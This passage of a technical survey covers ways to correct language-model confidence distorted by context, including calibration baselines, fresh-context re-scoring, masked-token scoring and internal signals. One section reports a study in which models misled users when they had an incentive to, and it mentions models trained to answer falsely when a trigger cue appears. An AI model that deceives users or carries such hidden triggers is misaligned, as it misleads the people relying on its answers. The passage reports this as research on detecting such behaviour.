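| Right | Knew the answer | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
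| Right | Did not know | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Knew the answer | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.09 | 0.175 |
| Wrong | Did not know | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the model's confidence is 0.25 too high. Subtracting $\Delta$ lowers it to 0.10, which is 0.60 too low. Subtraction works better in the third row, where the model already had good evidence against the document. The second and fourth rows have the same two scores, so no formula based on those scores can distinguish a true document from a false one when the model doesn't know the answer.

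Subtracting only part of $\Delta$ doesn't solve the problem, because the right share depends on the document's reliability and on what the model knew. The right share is 0% in the first row, 14% in the second (which gives the correct 0.70) and 30% in the third.

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much documents help and harm six open models answering trivia questions. Average accuracy was 61% with no document, 86% with a correct document, 34% with a copy in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and 51% with an unrelated document. If every document were either correct or altered to give a wrong answer, documents would raise average accuracy as long as more than about 52% of them were correct.

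Liu and colleagues also calculated $\Delta$ for the right answer. In four of the models, the right answer scored higher with the correct document than with the altered one on 85% of questions, and higher than with the unrelated one on 77%. This calculation requires knowing the right answer, so it can help researchers evaluate documents on a test set but cannot correct confidence in an unchecked answer.

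### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration keeps the context and removes the question's content instead. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Calibrate Before Use* for GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts with worked examples. They found that these models favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end or were common in the training data. In a factual recall test with four examples, a version of GPT-3 repeated one of the example answers in 50.2% of its replies, although an example answer was correct only 24.7% of the time. Changing the order of four examples in a sentiment task could raise accuracy from 54% to 93%.

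To estimate the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with "N/A". After one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive instead of 50%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input $\varnothing$ and picks the label with the highest result:

$$s(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid \varnothing, c)}$$

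Suppose a review gets 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative. Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives corrected scores of 0.97 and 1.05, so the label changes to negative. The correction raises the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs and reported accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points.

Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction, but the baseline is now the context without the question. The correction can still remove justified confidence. If randomly chosen examples justify a 0.71 probability that a vague review is positive, as in the earlier case, and the model gives 0.71 to both that review and the empty input, the correction lowers the review's probability to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues also say they are not aiming for calibration in the statistical sense.

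An empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the sentence, the model tends to predict "entailment", probably because the two texts match. A later variant that used random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this task.

Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the model's average prediction over a batch of real inputs. If the model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.65 across a set of reviews, the method divides each review's "positive" probability by 0.65. This works best when the labels in the batch are balanced. If 65% of the reviews really are positive, the average reflects no bias, and dividing by it removes confidence that was justified.

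### Re-scoring in a fresh context

Removing text is safest when the text contains no evidence about the answer, as with an earlier conversation or a first answer the model gave without reasoning. When Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer, the average 0.21 rise in confidence disappeared. But an answer such as "408" may depend on several lines of arithmetic, and deleting those lines also removes the reason for the model's confidence.

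Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested whether a model's low confidence in its own misleading answer came from the instructions it had been following. In a new conversation, they showed the same model only the original question and its final answer, without the earlier instructions, reasoning or confidence ratings. The model rated the answer's truth on a ten-step scale. In a separate prompt, they measured P(True) from a one-word reply.

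The table covers scenarios in which the models had an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. Another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

| Model | Answers | Original rating | Fresh rating | Fresh P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Not deceptive | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | Deceptive | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Not deceptive | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
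| GLM-4.7-Flash | Deceptive | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not deceptive | 0.76 | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Deceptive | 0.78 | 0.56 | – |

Re-scoring made the clearest difference for GPT-OSS. In the original conversation, it rated its deceptive answers as highly as its other answers, but in a fresh context it rated them much lower. This result rests on only 23 deceptive answers. In the other two models, the ratings changed less and in both directions, so the original context did not consistently inflate them.

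The original context can also lower confidence. When Qwen was instructed to give false answers to the same scenarios, it rated those answers at about 0.06 in the original conversation and about 0.22 in a fresh one. The instruction to lie therefore explained some of the low rating, but not most of it.

These results do not show whether re-scoring improves calibration, because Asad and colleagues grouped the answers by deception rather than correctness. The two fresh readings also conflicted for GLM, whose P(True) was near 0.9 for both groups. Asad and colleagues consider P(True) unreliable for that model.

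They also acknowledge that the answer remains visible during re-scoring, as it does in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' user-message remedy, so it can still influence the model. A fresh context would not have stopped Qwen3-8B from accepting several incompatible answers about the cello case, because the model already rated each one in a separate prompt. Hiding the answer completely means returning to its probability given the question alone, or to counting how often the model produces it, and these measures have problems with wording and computation.

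A fresh context that repeats the question also repeats any misleading text in it. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. With that cue present, two of the models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Re-scoring with the same message would leave the cue in place.

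### Hiding a token before scoring it

In a left-to-right model, a token cannot affect its own score, because the model scores it using only the text before it. Masked language models such as BERT use the text on both sides and are trained to predict tokens hidden behind a mask symbol. If the token being scored is left visible, the model can copy it, so a high probability does not show that the token fits the sentence.

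The usual solution is to hide each token in turn, score it from the rest of the sentence and add up the log-probabilities. For a sentence $S$ of $n$ tokens, this gives the pseudo-log-likelihood

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

where $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) reports that these scores matched or outperformed those of large left-to-right models at choosing among candidate transcriptions and translations.

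Hiding one token may not be enough, because the model can predict it from its neighbours. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to predict from the other two, even when the whole word is surprising in the sentence.

Suppose the three pieces of "souvenir" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 when the model can see the other two. Their product is 0.85. If we hide the current piece and all later ones, the probabilities might be 0.002 for "so", 0.5 for "uven" after "so", and 0.99 for "ir" after both. Their product is about 0.001, so the original method gives the word roughly 850 times as high a probability.

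Kauf and Ivanova recommend hiding the later pieces in this way. On a set of short sentences in which BERT split about 20% of the words, the original method tended to give higher scores to sentences with more tokens. Their version removed this tendency, and its scores agreed more closely with GPT-2's. They also tried hiding every piece of the word at once, but this scored split words too low because the model could not use the earlier pieces to predict the later ones.

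The choice of method had a smaller effect on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The recommended method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points in four models. The two sentences in each pair are closely matched, so inflation that affects both similarly partly cancels out.

The same problem can affect a whole answer. Hiding the year in "14 October 1066" has little effect if the year also appears in the next sentence. Testing whether a model can give the date without copying it requires hiding every copy, including those in retrieved documents.

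### Diffusion models that revise their own tokens

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in a few at a time, in any order, until none are left. In the standard design, it can't change a token after filling it in. Because it fills several positions at once without coordinating them, it can produce tokens that don't fit together. Several recent methods therefore have the model mask its weakest tokens again and refill them, which requires a score for tokens that are already visible.

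The model's ordinary predictions at visible positions are a poor basis for this score, because the training loss covers only hidden positions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, point out that earlier methods used those predictions anyway, took scores from a different version of the text, or chose tokens at random. They define a token's quality as the probability it would have if it were hidden:

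$$g_i(y) = p(x_i = y_i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ masked})$$

In "I eat a apple strudel", hiding "a" makes "an" or "the" much more probable, so "a" gets a low score. A valid token can also score low if many others would fit, such as "school" in "I … to school" when the verb is still masked. Kim and colleagues argue that replacing such a token does no harm, but its low score reflects aleatoric uncertainty, not an error.

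Calculating these scores directly would require one run of the model per token. PRISM instead trains a small extra output that scores all visible tokens in a single run. During training, it hides some tokens in a real text, has the model fill in a hidden position, and trains the extra output to predict whether the new token matches the original.

The extra output receives the new token as input but still learns the probability for the hidden position. This works because the model drew the token from the surrounding text alone, so the draw adds no information about the original. Suppose a blank was "Canberra" in 90% of the original texts and "Sydney" in 10%. Even if the model fills in "Sydney" half the time, only 10% of those guesses match the original, so the score for "Sydney" settles at 0.1. Like the interventions of Ortega and colleagues, this training prevents the model from treating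 its own output as evidence.

Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on Sudoku, short text and programming tasks. For the programming tasks, they fine-tuned LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in less than 500 GPU hours. *NAVIRA* (2026) builds on PRISM's score and adds randomness when choosing which tokens to mask again.

*Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) also trains a diffusion model to predict a confidence score for each token, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training and masks a fixed number of tokens with the lowest predicted probabilities. This improved image generation and generally worked better than choosing the tokens at random according to those probabilities. A score can therefore help a model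 revise its output even if it isn't a well-defined probability of correctness.

All these scores measure how well a token fits the rest of the text. If a text gives the same wrong date twice, hiding one copy leaves the other visible, and the visible copy makes the hidden one look probable. PRISM can detect a date that conflicts with its surroundings but may give a high score to a wrong date that the text repeats.

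### Signals of context use inside the model

Another approach leaves the text in place and looks inside the model for signs of where the answer came from. Unlike switching off entrainment heads, this does not change the model's answers. Liu and colleagues combined two measures. The external context score takes the context tokens that received the most attention, averages their vectors, and measures how closely this average matches the vector for the output token. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, change the predicted token probabilities. The combined score is

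$$\Psi = \text{external context score} - \lambda \cdot \text{parametric knowledge score}$$

where $\lambda$ puts the two measures on the same scale. A high $\Psi$ indicates that the answer relied more on the context. Liu and colleagues calculated it for the same question with different documents and compared it with the confidence the model stated. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each measure was higher with the correct document, averaged over four models.

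| Measure | Correct above altered | Correct above unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with the answer visible | 19.9 | 65.9 |
| Stated confidence, without the answer | 21.4 | 78.6 |
| $\Psi$ | 79.2 | 84.3 |

The percentages for stated confidence may be low partly because many ratings were tied, and only a strictly higher rating counted as a success. Even so, the models rarely gave a correct document a higher rating than one with a wrong answer inserted, although their internal activity usually differed between the two.

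That difference does not show whether the model knew the answer or copied it. $\Psi$ was usually highest with the correct document, so an answer copied from a good source can score well. Models may also rely less on a document that contradicts what they know, which would lower $\Psi$ for altered documents. $\Psi$ would not drop for this reason on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, where copying is riskiest. The results combine those questions with ones the model already knew. They also compare two documents for the same question, whereas a user often has only one.

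Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring knowledge when they gave the models no document, because the models then had none to copy from. They trained classifiers on the token probabilities implied by each layer to predict whether a trivia answer was correct. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for a confidence percentage the model stated after answering. One could run such a classifier on the question alone and compare its result with the answer the model gives after reading a document, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

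### Epistemic uncertainty when the document is given

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, studied epistemic uncertainty in models that answer questions from a supplied document. They compare the model's prediction $P$ for each token with the prediction $P^*$ of an ideal model, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\log P(y) = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

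The first part, the entropy of the ideal prediction, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the ideal one, is the epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody has the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible prompt. They prove that the epistemic part is at most $2\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $h^*$ and $h$ are the last-layer vectors of the ideal and actual models. Since $h^*$ is also unknown, they assume that three features account for most of the distance:

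- **Context reliance:** whether the model uses the document instead of its own knowledge.
- **Context comprehension:** whether it extracts the right information from the document.
- **Honesty:** whether it avoids giving an answer it represents as false.

The method finds a direction in the model's internal vectors for each feature by running the model with contrasting prompts. For context reliance, one prompt tells the model to use the context and the other tells it to use its own knowledge. For comprehension, one prompt contains the original document and the other contains the same document with the right answer added. The method then uses 256 labelled answers to choose the best layer for each feature and to fit three weights that predict correctness. The final score is therefore closer to a small correctness classifier than to a direct estimate of the epistemic part.

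Bakman and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about research papers, Wikipedia passages and long stories. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the method's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for length-normalised answer probability and 0.72 for a classifier trained directly on the internal vectors with the same number of labels. The method was also more robust than the classifier when the test questions came from a different dataset.

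The gains varied between models and datasets. The study also measured how much each score helps choose which answers to discard, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia questions, the method scored 0.67 and the next best scored 0.54. For Mistral 7B on the stories, the method scored 0.39 and the best alternative scored 0.56. Bakman and colleagues attribute this lower score to stories that were too long for Mistral's context window. With only 64 labelled answers, the method scored 0.38 for Mistral on the research papers, while plain answer probability scored 0.51.

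Context reliance, the feature most closely related to copying, did not consistently predict correctness on its own. It scored 0.61 for Mistral on the research papers but −0.17 for Llama on the stories, which is worse than discarding answers at random.

The method also treats reliance on the document as desirable, because its ideal model answers from the text. This is reasonable for questions about what a paper or story contains. But if the document states a wrong date, a model that repeats it could receive a low uncertainty score. The honesty feature might reveal a conflict if the model knew the right date, but Bakman and colleagues did not test documents with false answers inserted.
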